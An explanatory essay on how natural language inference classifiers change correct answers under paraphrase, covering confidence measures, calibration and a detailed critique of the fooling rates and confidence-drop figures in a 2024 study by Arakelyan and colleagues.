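# How language models lose confidence when a paraphrase changes their correct answer

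## Textual entailment, paraphrases and measures of confidence

The sentence "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face". It also entails the paraphrase "The sweat had built up on his face", but a language model may accept the first inference and reject the second. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) use these sentences to illustrate the problem in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*. They found that models were on average less confident in such changed answers than in the correct ones they had given before. This finding needs careful interpretation because "confidence" can refer to several measures, and because a model can be less sure of its mistakes than of its correct answers and still be much too sure of its mistakes. Any probabilities attached to the example below are invented.

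### The task

In natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how their meanings relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither holds.

Large collections of such pairs come from ordinary readers rather than logicians. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, puppies running to catch a stick as the possible one, and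 pets sitting on a couch as the false one. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) applied a similar method to ten genres of written and spoken English, from government reports to telephone calls, to produce the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI (or MNLI). In MultiNLI, an entailed sentence is one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. This is looser than logical consequence, since the workers could draw on what they knew about the world, such as the fact that a brow is part of a face.

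NLI is used as a test of understanding because it isolates meaning better than most tasks do. A bad translation can come from misunderstanding the original sentence or from failing to write a fluent one in the other language, whereas NLI requires only a label. Williams and colleagues argue that the only hard machine-learning problem a system must solve to succeed at NLI is representing what the sentences mean, including quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. For some years NLI scores were a standard way to rank language models, but they have since gone out of fashion. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) counted GPT-3 as the only major large-model release to report one, although most of the benchmarks they tested still separated larger models from smaller ones.

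A model might find the right label without representing the meaning. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned for natural language inference reach human accuracy on held-out pairs from the corpus they trained on, but it cites experiments in which BERT, an early model of this type, seemed to rely mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues. Paraphrases can test for this, because a model that labels a pair by its meaning should keep the same label when a rewording preserves that meaning. High accuracy on the original wording does not show whether it does.

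People also disagree about the labels. In SNLI, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had relabelled. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI errors by Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise is that Cuba would dislike being annexed and the hypothesis is that annexing it is a great idea. Of 100 human annotators, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral, which was the model's answer. Such disagreement is less of a problem for a paraphrase test, because two equivalent hypotheses deserve the same label whatever that label is. It still affects the measurement of confidence, because a model that splits its probability between two labels may be doing the right thing on a pair like the one about Cuba.

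### From scores to probabilities

A classifier trained for NLI ends in three numbers called logits, one for each label. They can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. Suppose that, for the perspiration premise and the first hypothesis, the logits are 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model answers "entailment", and there are three common ways to put a number on how strongly it does so.

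- **Top probability** is the largest of the three probabilities, here 0.844.
- **Margin** is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 3 − 1 = 2. Because softmax uses exponentials, a margin of 2 makes the first choice e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second.
- **Entropy** is −Σ p ln p, which here comes to 0.143 + 0.248 + 0.133 = 0.524. It measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 when one label takes everything to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when all three are equal, so higher entropy means less confidence.

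Top probability, entropy and margin usually agree on which prediction is more confident, but with three labels they can differ. Compare the probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) with (0.54, 0.45, 0.01). The second set is more confident by top probability, which is higher, and by entropy, which is lower (0.74 against 1.04). But its margin, the difference in log probability between the top two labels, is much smaller (0.18 against 0.69). Two studies that use different measures could therefore reach different conclusions about the same answers without either being wrong.

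At each step, a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax runs over all of them rather than over three labels. To measure the model's confidence in an NLI label, researchers have to decide which tokens to count. Madaan and colleagues offer the labels as lettered options and compare the probabilities of the letters. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) add up the log-probabilities of the tokens that spell each label, then rescale the results so that the labels' probabilities sum to one. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) study multiple-choice questions rather than NLI and use the answer letter's probability from the softmax over the whole vocabulary.

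These choices change the measured confidence. If a model puts 0.30 on "entailment", 0.10 on each of the other two labels and the remaining 0.50 on other ways of starting a reply, its confidence is 0.30 over the vocabulary and 0.60 over the labels. Labels that split into more tokens also tend to be penalised, because each extra token multiplies in another factor of at most one, and rescaling over the labels does not undo this. A common correction, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is to take the T-th root of the probability of a sequence of T tokens. Even with this correction, token probabilities may be a poor basis for measuring confidence. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes raw token probabilities as often saturated, meaning that they bunch near the maximum whether or not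 the answer is right. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words when asked (verbalized confidence), but this may not match its token probabilities.

Fine-tuned classifiers are still hard for small generative models to beat on NLI. Of the five small generative models that Dikaios and colleagues tested, the best, Gemma 2 9B, labelled 81% of MultiNLI pairs correctly. The published figure for DeBERTa Large, a classifier several years older, is 91%.

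### Confidence in the answer given, and probability of the correct answer

All three measures describe the answer that the model gives, right or wrong. This is its predictive confidence. The probability that the model assigns to the *correct* label is a different quantity, and it is easy to confuse the two because they coincide as long as the model is right. They separate at a flip, meaning a change from a correct answer to a wrong one when the wording changes. Here are three invented outcomes for the reworded hypothesis about sweat, all of them flips from entailment to neutral:

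| | Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Probability of entailment (correct) | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Flip, confidence falls | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.331 | 0.547 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Flip, confidence unchanged | 1, 3, 0 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Flip, confidence rises | 0.5, 4, 0 | 0.029 | 0.954 | 3.5 | 0.22 |

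The probability of the correct label drops in every case, and this is almost guaranteed by arithmetic. Once another label has overtaken the correct one, the correct one has less than half of the total probability, so it must have fallen if it started above one half. If it started lower, it could rise and still lose, for example by going from 0.40 to 0.45 while another label goes from 0.35 to 0.50. In both situations, the correct label loses its lead over the strongest other label.

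When a paraphrase flips a correct answer, the fall in that answer's probability is mostly a restatement of the flip. A fall in predictive confidence is a finding, because confidence could either rise or fall when the answer flips. Confidence after the flip also indicates how far the paraphrase moved the model, since a small shift can flip the answer but leaves the model close to a tie, while a confident wrong answer takes a large shift. In the table, entailment starts 2 logits ahead of neutral. The low-confidence flip leaves it 0.5 behind, a shift of 2.5, and the high-confidence flip leaves it 3.5 behind, a shift of 5.5.

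### Calibration and overconfidence

To tell whether a given level of confidence is justified, we also have to compare it with accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) calls a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

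The usual summary statistic is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For example, suppose a model answers 100 NLI questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.75. If it gets 48 of the first group (80%) and 20 of the second (50%) right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.25, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19. The model is overconfident at both levels, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in each.

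Of the same answers, the 68 correct ones have an average confidence of 0.89 and the 32 errors an average of 0.83. The model is less confident when it is wrong, but it is still overconfident in its errors. If it had been calibrated, its confidence levels would have been 0.80 and 0.50 instead of 0.95 and 0.75, and the errors would have averaged 0.61.

That comparison with a calibrated model is necessary because errors taken alone always look overconfident. Their accuracy is zero, but even a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.8 confidence to some of its wrong answers. Accuracy is also zero on any set of flips to a wrong answer, so the expected calibration error (ECE) there would equal the average confidence. A drop in confidence at flips is therefore compatible with either good or terrible calibration, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the unflipped answers as well.

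A confidence estimator can have a low ECE even if it cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of answers, half of which were expected to be correct, and an estimator that assigned 0.5 to every one. Its ECE was 0.00. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The two-level model above scores about 0.67, so its confidence gives some information about correctness even though it is too high.

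Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found most of them clearly overconfident. Among the ten most accurate models, however, wrong answers reliably had lower top probabilities than correct ones. The AUROC for separating the two ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. It rose with accuracy across models, whereas calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Those models are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, also found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, and there was some underconfidence on the easiest.

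The causes of this are only partly clear. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further just by becoming more confident. Poor calibration isn't inevitable, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later image classifiers that were both accurate and well calibrated. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute much of the problem to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which can damage calibration while accuracy improves.

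Lower confidence in errors is the less well-supported half of the pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear separation between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers. Some wrong answers received close to zero confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the model itself. That study measured confidence in an answer already in the conversation, whereas Plaut and colleagues measured the answer's probability as the model produced it, so the two results may not conflict. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that models will have lower confidence in their errors, including flips, on every measure.

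## The 2024 experiment: how often reworded hypotheses change a correct answer

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much confidence dropped when a rewording changed a model's correct answer, so the meaning of the drop depends on how they selected these cases. They reworded each hypothesis five times and looked for any version that changed a correct answer. They also used the model under test to determine which rewordings counted as paraphrases.

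### The procedure

The experiment used six classifiers that their developers had already fine-tuned on MultiNLI: BART-large, a smaller model derived from it called DistilBART, RoBERTa-large, and DeBERTa in three sizes. All are language models of roughly BERT's generation. The in-domain test used 10,000 MultiNLI pairs. The out-of-domain tests used 10,000 SNLI pairs and 3,200 pairs from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset in three rounds that people wrote in order to fool such models. For each model and dataset, the procedure was:

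1. Run the model on the original pairs and keep only the ones it labels correctly. For DeBERTa-xlarge, this leaves 91% of the MultiNLI pairs but only 35% of ANLI's second round.
2. Ask flan-t5-xl, a generative model trained to follow instructions, to rephrase the hypothesis while preserving its meaning. The premise stays as it is.
3. Give the classifier the original hypothesis as premise and the paraphrase as hypothesis, then swap them. Keep the paraphrase only if the classifier answers "entailment" both times.
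4. Continue until five different paraphrases have passed.
5. Pair each paraphrase with the original premise and compare the new label with the old one.

The paraphrases stay close to the originals. A MultiNLI hypothesis had 14.3 tokens on average and shared about 13.3 of them with its paraphrase.

Two annotators also checked 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and paraphrase. They marked 99% as equivalent, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94. Yes-or-no judgements can't produce both figures, so the annotators may have used a finer scale. If both call 99 pairs equivalent, they either agree on the remaining pair, which makes kappa 1, or disagree on it, which makes kappa 0.

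The small sample is a bigger problem. The check found one bad paraphrase in 100, and each item has five paraphrases. If 1% of paraphrases change the meaning, and do so independently, about 5% of items contain at least one bad paraphrase. But one failure in 100 is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would affect 23% of items. Many of these paraphrases would not change the correct label, so the figures are upper limits on the share of items with a wrong label. Bad paraphrases should be more common among those that changed the model's answer, so a sample drawn from that group would have been much more informative.

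### What the fooling rates count

The relaxed fooling rate is the share of originally correct items for which at least one of the five paraphrases changes the label:

$$r_r = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\mathcal{M}(p_i, h_i'^{\,j}) \neq \mathcal{M}(p_i, h_i)\ \text{for at least one } j \in \{1,\dots,5\}\right]$$

Here $n'$ is the number of items that the model labelled correctly, $\mathcal{M}(p_i, h_i)$ is its label for premise $p_i$ and hypothesis $h_i$, and $h_i'^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th paraphrase of that hypothesis. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

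The paper's formula for this rate has the condition reversed. It defines R as 1 when the label changes, but then counts the items that have some paraphrase with R ≠ 1, meaning one that leaves the label *unchanged*. On MultiNLI that would give at least 87%, whereas the paper reports 12.9% and describes the rate in words as above. Arakelyan's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2024), prints the same inequality. The reversal looks like a typo that did not affect the results.

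The strict fooling rate is meant to count only drastic changes, from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. Neutral has no opposite, so the rate counts every change from neutral.

These are the results, averaged over the six models:

| Dataset | Accuracy on original wording | Relaxed fooling rate | Lowest and highest model | Strict fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.9% | 12.9% | 11.5%, 16.8% | 6.6% |
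| SNLI | 86.7% | 16.5% | 13.4%, 23.7% | 10.2% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45.3% | 41.3% | 30.7%, 52.3% | 30.0% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 31.6% | 48.5% | 42.8%, 57.5% | 31.3% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.0% | 48.2% | 42.4%, 53.2% | 27.0% |

The paper's headline figures are 12.9% in-domain and 23.7% out-of-domain. The out-of-domain figure averages the results on SNLI and ANLI, weighting each dataset by its full size, even though the experiment discarded the items that the models got wrong. ANLI makes up 24% of the full set of pairs but only about 12% of the correct answers. Weighting by the items tested instead gives an out-of-domain figure of about 20%.

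Rewording a hypothesis once probably lowers accuracy by much less than 12.9%, even though Arakelyan and colleagues call these figures "performance degradations" in their abstract. The rate counts an item as fooled if any of its five paraphrases changes the answer. On MultiNLI, the chance that a single paraphrase does so could be anywhere from 2.6%, if every fooled item has exactly one harmful paraphrase, to 12.9%, if all five are harmful. Arakelyan and colleagues do not report where in this range it falls.

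A smaller study gives some idea of how often a single paraphrase changes a correct answer. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested one human-checked paraphrase per item. A RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI changed 5.5% of its correct answers. This result is only loosely comparable with the 2024 experiment, because the task had only two labels (entailed or not) and they reworded some of the premises too. The classifier also changed 20.9% of its wrong answers. With two labels, each of those changes corrected an error, so overall accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. The 2024 experiment excludes such corrections because it starts from correct answers.

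### Distillation and model size

DistilBART was made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It had a higher fooling rate than BART-large on all five datasets, for example 16.8% against 12.4% on MultiNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues put the average difference at 18.4%, which must be a relative increase of some kind, since the gaps range from 1.0 to 9.4 percentage points. They conclude that distillation makes models forget compositional semantics, the way word meanings combine into the meaning of a sentence. One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as DistilBART was also about three percentage points less accurate on the original wording of MultiNLI and SNLI.

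The paper concludes that larger models are almost as limited as smaller ones. The rate of changed answers falls from 13.8% to 11.5% on MultiNLI between the base and extra-large DeBERTa. On SNLI it falls from 17.0% to 13.4%, then rises to 14.7%. The first round of ANLI is an exception, where the rate falls steadily from 49.0% to 30.7% while accuracy rises from 35% to 53%. Size seems to help where it also makes the model much better at the task. None of the six models is a large generative model, so the experiment can't show whether the trend continues.

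### Correct answers that may be guesses

The highest fooling rates all come from ANLI, where it is doubtful how well the models could do the task to begin with. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a model would mislabel. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and that other people verified. In the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 25.4% and 22.1% on those test sets, below the 33% expected from guessing. In the 2024 experiment, RoBERTa-large scored about 27% on both rounds, and the six models averaged 32% to 33%.

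When accuracy is at chance, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has worked out how the two sentences relate. A model that ignored their meaning would still be right on about a third of the items, and the first step of the procedure would keep those items. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that many of the answers that changed were probably lucky guesses. If so, these changes don't show that rewording disrupted an understanding the model had. The highest rate, 57.49% for DistilBART on the second round, is about 189 changed answers out of 328.

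The models' answers were more consistent than random guessing would produce. If the models had drawn a new label at random for each paraphrase, their answers would have changed at least once on 99.6% of the items. The models respond to features of the sentences that rewording mostly leaves unchanged, even though those features have little to do with the correct label.

The main problem with ANLI is that its items are too hard for these models, not that its labels are wrong. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert checked all 3,200 development pairs by hand and disagreed with the official label on only 2% to 3%. Because ANLI is so hard, MultiNLI and SNLI are much better evidence about rewording, and their fooling rates are 12.9% and 16.5%.

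### How many flips go to the opposite label

Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that more than half of the changes go to the opposite label, citing a strict rate of 6.58% on MultiNLI out of a relaxed rate of 12.92%. This would be a serious failure, since the models would be treating a sentence as certainly true in one wording and certainly false in another. The breakdown by correct label does not support it:

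| Dataset | Entailment: any change | Entailment: to contradiction | Neutral: any change | Contradiction: any change | Contradiction: to entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 13.41% | 2.78% | 14.33% | 11.17% | 3.69% |
| SNLI | 18.73% | 9.54% | 19.42% | 11.82% | 2.92% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 41.97% | 21.64% | 38.62% | 44.57% | 29.17% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.28% | 20.84% | 49.41% | 50.80% | 21.89% |
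| ANLI, round 3 | 52.00% | 11.65% | 47.18% | 46.50% | 16.42% |

On MultiNLI, true reversals account for 2.78 of the 13.41 points for entailment and 3.69 of the 11.17 for contradiction, or about a quarter of the flips from those two labels. The strict rate is half of the relaxed rate only because it includes all 14.33 points for neutral. Without neutral, reversals are a majority of flips only in the first round of ANLI. Even these shares overstate how common reversals are, because an item counts if just one of its five paraphrases causes a reversal.

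The paper is right that the problem isn't confined to one label, since all three labels have relaxed rates between 11% and 15% on MultiNLI. But most flips on that dataset are between neutral and either entailment or contradiction. Slightly different wording can sometimes justify a change from entailment to neutral, because the model is then treating the hypothesis as uncertain rather than false.

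### What mutual entailment proves

The paper's argument that rewording never justifies a change of label depends on the filter in step 3. If two sentences really entail each other, they must have the same relation to every premise. Here p is a premise, h a hypothesis and h′ a paraphrase of h. If p entails h and h entails h′, then p entails h′. If p contradicts h and h′ entails h, then p contradicts h′, because h′ can be true only if h is. And if p is neutral towards h, it must be neutral towards h′, because if p entailed or contradicted h′, the same arguments with h and h′ swapped would show that p entailed or contradicted h. The first two cases use opposite directions of entailment, so the filter has to check both.

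Every flip in the experiment is therefore a conflict between the model's own labels. DeBERTa might give "entailment" for p and h, for h and h′, and for h′ and h, but "neutral" for p and h′. Under strict entailment, these four labels can't all be correct, regardless of the human annotations or the quality of the paraphrase. They break a rule that the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls transitivity consistency. Its example is Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow doesn't have feet.

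I think this is the strongest part of the design, but it doesn't identify which of the four labels is wrong.

The model may have made its mistake in the filter, by accepting a paraphrase that does not mean the same as the original. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) split SNLI hypotheses into smaller statements and found that some of GPT-4o's inconsistencies arose because it misjudged whether a hypothesis entailed one of its own parts. The filter depends on the same kind of judgement. Arakelyan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that NLI models rely heavily on word overlap. A hypothesis and its paraphrase share most of their words, so a model that relies on overlap would tend to answer "entailment" in both directions even if the one word that differs changes the meaning.

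Entailment in NLI datasets is also looser than the proof requires. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls letting annotators decide what follows from what "entailment by democracy", and points out that it provides no standard for whether an inference is correct. Loose entailment doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. Suppose people accept an inference when it is at least 90% likely to hold. If the premise makes h 92% likely, and the premise and h together make h′ 95% likely, the premise alone may make h′ only 87% likely. People would then accept both steps but reject the inference from the premise to h′, and a model that did the same would not be inconsistent.

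Small shifts of this kind get past human checks. Verma and colleagues removed 52 (4%) of the 1,178 paraphrased examples left after crowdworkers had approved the wording, because the original label might no longer apply. Even the example they print to illustrate their dataset changes a cost that "is expected to top" $150 million into one that "will top" it. The label still applies because the hypothesis says "probably". Without that word, the original premise would not settle whether the hypothesis was true, but the paraphrased one would entail it. Their paraphrases had to differ more from the originals than those of 2024, so 4% is probably too high for the later experiment, but each item there had five paraphrases rather than one, and so more chances of a changed label.

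The filter could also make the fooling rate too low. It discards any rewording that the model fails to recognise as equivalent, and those are probably the ones most likely to change its answer. Each model also filters its own paraphrases, so the six models were tested on different sets. A model that accepts looser paraphrases may change its answer more often for that reason alone, which further complicates the comparison between BART and DistilBART.

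### Items on which people disagree

Some flips may be due more to the item than to the paraphrase. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. To prevent careless labeling, they screened annotators with easy items and kept testing them throughout. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, to study disagreement, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

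Much of the disagreement among annotators persisted. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. A model that represents this pair well should give those labels nearly equal probability, so a tiny difference in wording is enough to change its answer. Such a change is still an inconsistency, but it is weak evidence that the model has misunderstood either sentence.

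In other cases, the new majority label differed from the official one. This happened for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets they came from. In one SNLI pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If a model answers "entailment" to the original and "neutral" to a paraphrase, the 2024 experiment counts this as a correct answer made wrong by rewording, although most people would say the second answer was right.

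In ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues found that model accuracy also varies with human agreement, falling from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Flips are probably more common on low-agreement pairs too, but the 2024 paper does not sort its flips by human agreement.

RoBERTa-large matched the official label on about 1,080 (67%) of the 1,599 low-agreement MultiNLI pairs. In the 2024 experiment, about 1,050 of RoBERTa-large's 9,056 correct MultiNLI answers flipped. If half of those 1,080 answers flipped, which is close to the rate on ANLI, they would account for about half of all the flips. The two RoBERTa-large classifiers had different training data, and the 50% is only a guess, so this rough calculation shows only that there are enough contested items to matter.

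## The drop in confidence in the 2024 experiment, and how large it is

Arakelyan and colleagues measured confidence by label spread (σ), the standard deviation of the three probabilities that a classifier gives to entailment, neutral and contradiction. They averaged σ separately over the original sentence pairs, the paraphrased pairs on which a model kept its answer, and the paraphrased pairs on which it flipped. The average was high for the original pairs and, on most datasets, slightly higher for paraphrases that kept the answer. It was about 0.1 lower for paraphrases that flipped the answer.

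That 0.1 is the only figure for the drop in the paper's text, and it is an average over six models and all the datasets. The values for each dataset appear only in a chart, which Arakelyan reprints in his thesis. The paper calls the drop significant but gives no test or margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the drop is measured from the average for the original pairs or the average for the paraphrases that kept the answer, but the two are close enough that it matters little.

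The weighting of the datasets could matter more. If each round of ANLI counts as much as MultiNLI, ANLI makes up three fifths of the average, even though accuracy on two of its three rounds was no better than guessing. The drop on MultiNLI alone could be well above or below 0.1.

### From label spread to probabilities

Three probabilities that sum to one always average 1/3, so their variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(p_k-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2}{3}-\frac{1}{9}$$

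The confidence score reaches its maximum, √(2/9) ≈ 0.471, when the model is certain, with probabilities of (1, 0, 0). An even tie between two labels, (0.5, 0.5, 0), still scores 0.236, half the maximum, and only a three-way tie scores 0. A drop of 0.1 is about a fifth of the full scale, but more than two fifths of the distance from certainty to a two-way tie.

If σ falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and one other label has all the remaining probability, the first choice's probability p falls from about 0.97 to about 0.82. These values come from the sum of the squared probabilities, p² + (1 − p)², which must equal 3 × (σ² + 1/9), or 0.941 when σ is 0.45. Splitting the remainder evenly between the other two labels raises the second figure only to 0.83. In the two-label case, the first choice goes from about 32 times as probable as the runner-up to about 4.5 times, so the margin falls from 3.5 logits to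 1.5.

The published figure is an average, and an average σ only sets limits on the average top probability. The average top probability is highest if every answer splits its remaining probability evenly, because p then equals 1/3 + √2σ. For any average σ above 0.236, it is lowest if some answers are certain and the rest are two-way ties. The table applies these limits to a fall of 0.1 from four possible starting points.

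| Average σ before | Average top probability before | Average σ after | Average top probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | about 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.78–0.86 |
| 0.45 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.35 | 0.74–0.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.30 | 0.64–0.76 |
| 0.35 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.25 | 0.53–0.69 |

Arakelyan and colleagues describe the models' confidence on the original pairs as great, so the upper rows are more likely. If either of the top two rows applies, the models gave their wrong answers an average probability of roughly three quarters or more, which is lower than their confidence on the original pairs but still a clear preference for the wrong label.

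The slight rise in σ for paraphrases that kept the answer is harder to convert into a change in logit margin, because σ barely changes between very confident answers. Raising the top probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 logits to the margin but only 0.006 to σ.

### How far the predictions moved

Another result from the same experiment suggests that many flips involved large shifts in probability. Arakelyan and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the label probabilities for the original pair and the paraphrased pair. This measure is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) if they don't overlap. It was 0.51 higher for paraphrases that flipped the answer than for those that didn't.

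For comparison, a move from 0.97 confidence in the correct label to 0.82 in a wrong one gives a divergence of 0.55, while a move from 0.55 in the correct label to 0.55 in a wrong one gives less than 0.01. Small shifts between nearly tied labels therefore can't account for an average gap of 0.51.

The paper's description of the calculation is unclear. According to the text, the researchers averaged the probabilities within each group and then compared the averages. But flips in different directions would mostly cancel out in such an average and leave a divergence close to zero, so the figure more probably comes from comparing the pairs one by one. The paper also doesn't give the base of the logarithm, and some software returns the square root of the divergence. If 0.51 is a square root, a move from 0.97 on the correct label to between 0.53 and 0.67 on the wrong one would be enough to produce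 it. That shift is still large, but it leaves the model much less confident in its wrong answer than if 0.51 were the divergence itself.

### Whether the same items lost confidence

The two averages apparently cover different items, so the gap between them doesn't show a loss of confidence. The first average covers every item that the model originally answered correctly. The average for flips covers only the paraphrases that changed an answer, so most items contribute nothing to it, and an item that flipped on all five paraphrases counts five times.

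The classifiers may have been less certain about the items that flip to begin with. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of small changes to French inputs, found that flips were concentrated among less certain items in all six models it covers. If the same is true of the NLI classifiers, grouping the paraphrases by whether the answer changed also tends to group the items by the classifiers' confidence on the original wording. That could produce both the rise and the fall even if confidence didn't change on any item.

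This invented example has ten items, each with one paraphrase. The answer changes only for items 9 and 10. The arrows show σ before and after paraphrasing.

| | Items 1–8 | Items 9–10 | Average, original wording | Average, answer kept | Average, answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No item changes confidence | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Flipped items lose confidence | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
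| Flipped items gain confidence | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The three averages are the same in every row, and they match the published pattern of a slight rise and a larger fall. But confidence on the flipped items stays the same in the top row, falls by 0.08 in the middle row and rises by 0.04 in the bottom row. So we can't tell from the published averages whether confidence on the flipped items fell at all.

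If selection alone explains the rise, we can estimate how large the rise should be. If rewording never changed confidence, the average for the original pairs would be a weighted average of the averages for paraphrases that flip the answer and those that don't. If a share f of the paraphrases flip the answer, and these average 0.1 below the original pairs, the rest must average 0.1 × f/(1 − f) above them. On MultiNLI, f is between 2.6% and 12.9%, so the rise should be 0.003 to 0.015, which fits the paper's "slightly". On the last two rounds of ANLI, f is between about 10% and 48%, so the rise should be 0.01 to 0.09. If the actual rise isn't larger where flips are more common, selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

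A paired comparison would separate the two effects, and it wouldn't require running the models again, since every classifier has already labelled both wordings. For each flip, one would take σ for the paraphrase and subtract σ for the original wording of the same item. The gap between the groups then splits into two parts:

$$\bar\sigma^{\,\text{after}}_{\text{flip}}-\bar\sigma^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{all}} = \left(\bar\sigma^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{flip}}-\bar\sigma^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{all}}\right)+\left(\bar\sigma^{\,\text{after}}_{\text{flip}}-\bar\sigma^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{flip}}\right)$$

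The subscript "flip" refers to the items that flipped, each counted once per flip, and "all" refers to every item the model originally got right. The first bracket is how much less confident the model already was on the flipped items in their original wording. The second is how much its confidence changed when its answer changed. In the invented example, the gap of −0.08 splits into −0.08 and 0 in the top row, 0 and −0.08 in the middle row, and −0.12 and +0.04 in the bottom row. The published results lack only the average σ of the flipped items before rewording.

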